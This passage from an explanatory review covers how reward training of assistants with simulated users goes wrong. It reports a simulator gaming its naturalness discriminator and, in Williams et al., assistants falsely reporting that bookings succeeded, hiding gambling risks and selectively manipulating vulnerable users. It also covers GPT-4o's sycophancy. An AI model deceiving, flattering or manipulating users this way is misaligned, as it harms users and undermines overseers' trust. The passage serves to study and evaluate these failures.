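$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

With the same $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten. An error in an early turn counts for more because it changes everything after it. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically, but this is only an upper limit. The limit is quadratic because it adds up rewards from every turn. With one reward at the end, as in their experiments, the same argument gives a limit proportional to the number of turns.

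### Simulators that cheat at sounding human

If unrealistic users are the problem, one could train the simulator to be more realistic. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two strong language models prompted to act as users revealed 70–77%. An assistant that trains with these simulated users gets less practice at finding out what users leave unsaid.

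Gul and colleagues built a user simulator by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the user's side of real chats, then trained it further with GRPO. The reward combined coverage of the user's task, a proper ending and naturalness. A discriminator, which is a small classifier, scored naturalness by estimating whether a person wrote all the user's messages in a conversation. This is a conversation-level score, and the simulator learned to exploit it. Within 75 steps, it got the maximum naturalness reward from a fixed discriminator by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

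Retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations worked better. The table compares this with the alternatives. A conversation passes the naturalness test if at least one of three detectors rates it more likely human than not. It is valid if it also covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly and avoids basic errors such as copying the instructions.

| Source of the naturalness reward | Passes naturalness test | Valid |
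|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Reward training without naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Language model rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Language model comparing with a real chat | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users, for comparison | 100% | 80.2% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator sound less human than training without a naturalness reward did. Having a judge read every turn is therefore not enough to keep the conversation from getting worse.

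Even the successful version is less convincing than its pass rate suggests. Gul and colleagues say that reward training improved the simulator's grasp of the task without sacrificing naturalness, but two of the three detectors scored its conversations as less natural afterwards. The strictest detector, which they trained to recognise this simulator, gave its conversations an average score of 25.3 out of 100 before reward training and 9.4 after. Real conversations scored 96.4. The pass rate rose because a conversation needs a favourable score from only one detector, and a commercial detector of AI-written text scored the new conversations as more human.

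### Earning a good rating by influencing the user

Even with real users and accurate ratings, there would still be a problem, because the assistant can affect how people feel when they give the rating, and training reinforces whatever gets a better reaction.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. A language model playing the user rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10, and the average rating over the conversation was the reward. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

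In one setting, the assistant's booking tool always failed. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users were considering something risky, such as gambling, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they tried it. The assistant learned not to mention the dangers.

Most of the evidence comes from these conversations, which had only one or two replies. The advice setting still shows how a conversation-level reward can favour replies that influence what the user does. Suppose an honest warning about gambling is rated 7, the user decides not to gamble, and the next reply is rated 6. Encouragement is rated only 6, but the user gambles, enjoys it, and rates the next reply 9. Training on each reply's own rating favours the warning, while training on the conversation's average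 rating favours the encouragement, by 7.5 to 6.5.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than it did with shorter ones, so the effect of length is still unknown.

The assistant could also learn to influence only some people. In simulated therapy chats, Williams and colleagues made 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage them and gave everyone else proper advice. Each user's description had hinted at who was gullible, so a follow-up gave both groups identical opening messages. Half of the users were now vulnerable, and the assistant had to identify them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. In a related test with only subtle hints, it struggled to distinguish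 the groups in one turn but did so easily in two.

Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after training.

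No real people took part, and the settings were designed so that harmful behaviour would earn higher ratings. For example, a booking tool that never works is not typical. The experiments show that ordinary training can find harmful strategies when they raise ratings, but they can't show how often such strategies would raise real ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version happened with real users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main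 reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update included several other changes, including to memory, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed.

OpenAI describes its training rewards as applying to single responses, so GPT‑4o's sycophancy was not a failure of a conversation-level reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

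Counting later ratings would help with the customer who finds out a day later that no parcel is coming. It would help less where people never discover that they were misled. As the gambling example shows, it can also reward an assistant for changing what the user does.

Feedback from the user's side can still be useful. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared rewards taken directly from a simulated user with rewards from a separate judge. Assistants trained on the simulator's reward did better, and training took much less computation. But the test checked the assistants' responses against lists of task requirements. An assistant could meet every requirement and still flatter its users, so the result doesn't show whether an assistant can raise this reward by influencing the simulated user.

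### Checks from outside the training loop

In these experiments, the training reward showed no sign of trouble. MindEval revealed problems in the counselling model, and testing with GPT-4.1 as the user revealed problems in the LOGIGEN agent. An outside evaluation should therefore use a different judge and a different user from those used in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses one set of judge models for training and another for testing, because judges tend to favour long answers and text like their own. New judges won't help if all the conversations still come from the same simulated user.

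A measure also stops being independent once developers use it to choose a model. If they test many versions and keep the one with the best MindEval score, part of that score is luck, so they need a second measure or new conversations for the final result. For the same reason, comparing the final scores of 3.37 and 3.80 is fairer than comparing the two peak scores.

People can notice faults that nobody has thought to measure. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. People checking for such faults need to read whole conversations, because some faults, such as the loops in early chatbots, can't show up in a single reply. They also need to compare many conversations, because a reply like "Okay" looks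 fine in any one of them. They need the record of what the booking tool did to catch a false claim about a booking.

Random sampling can easily miss behaviour that targets a small group of users. If an assistant misleads only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of theirs. Reviewers would do better to sample separately from groups who may be easier to influence, such as people who seek personal advice or say they rely on the assistant.

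Fluency, relevance and the targeted quality need separate scores. The clearest case is the unreadable summaries with high ROUGE, but another is the counselling model, where the overall score fell by 0.30 while the score for natural language fell by 0.77. Separate averages, however, don't show whether any single conversation is both fluent and relevant. If half of a model's conversations are fluent but off the subject and the other half are relevant but garbled, it scores 50% on both qualities without producing one good conversation. Gul and colleagues therefore also count the conversations that meet every standard.
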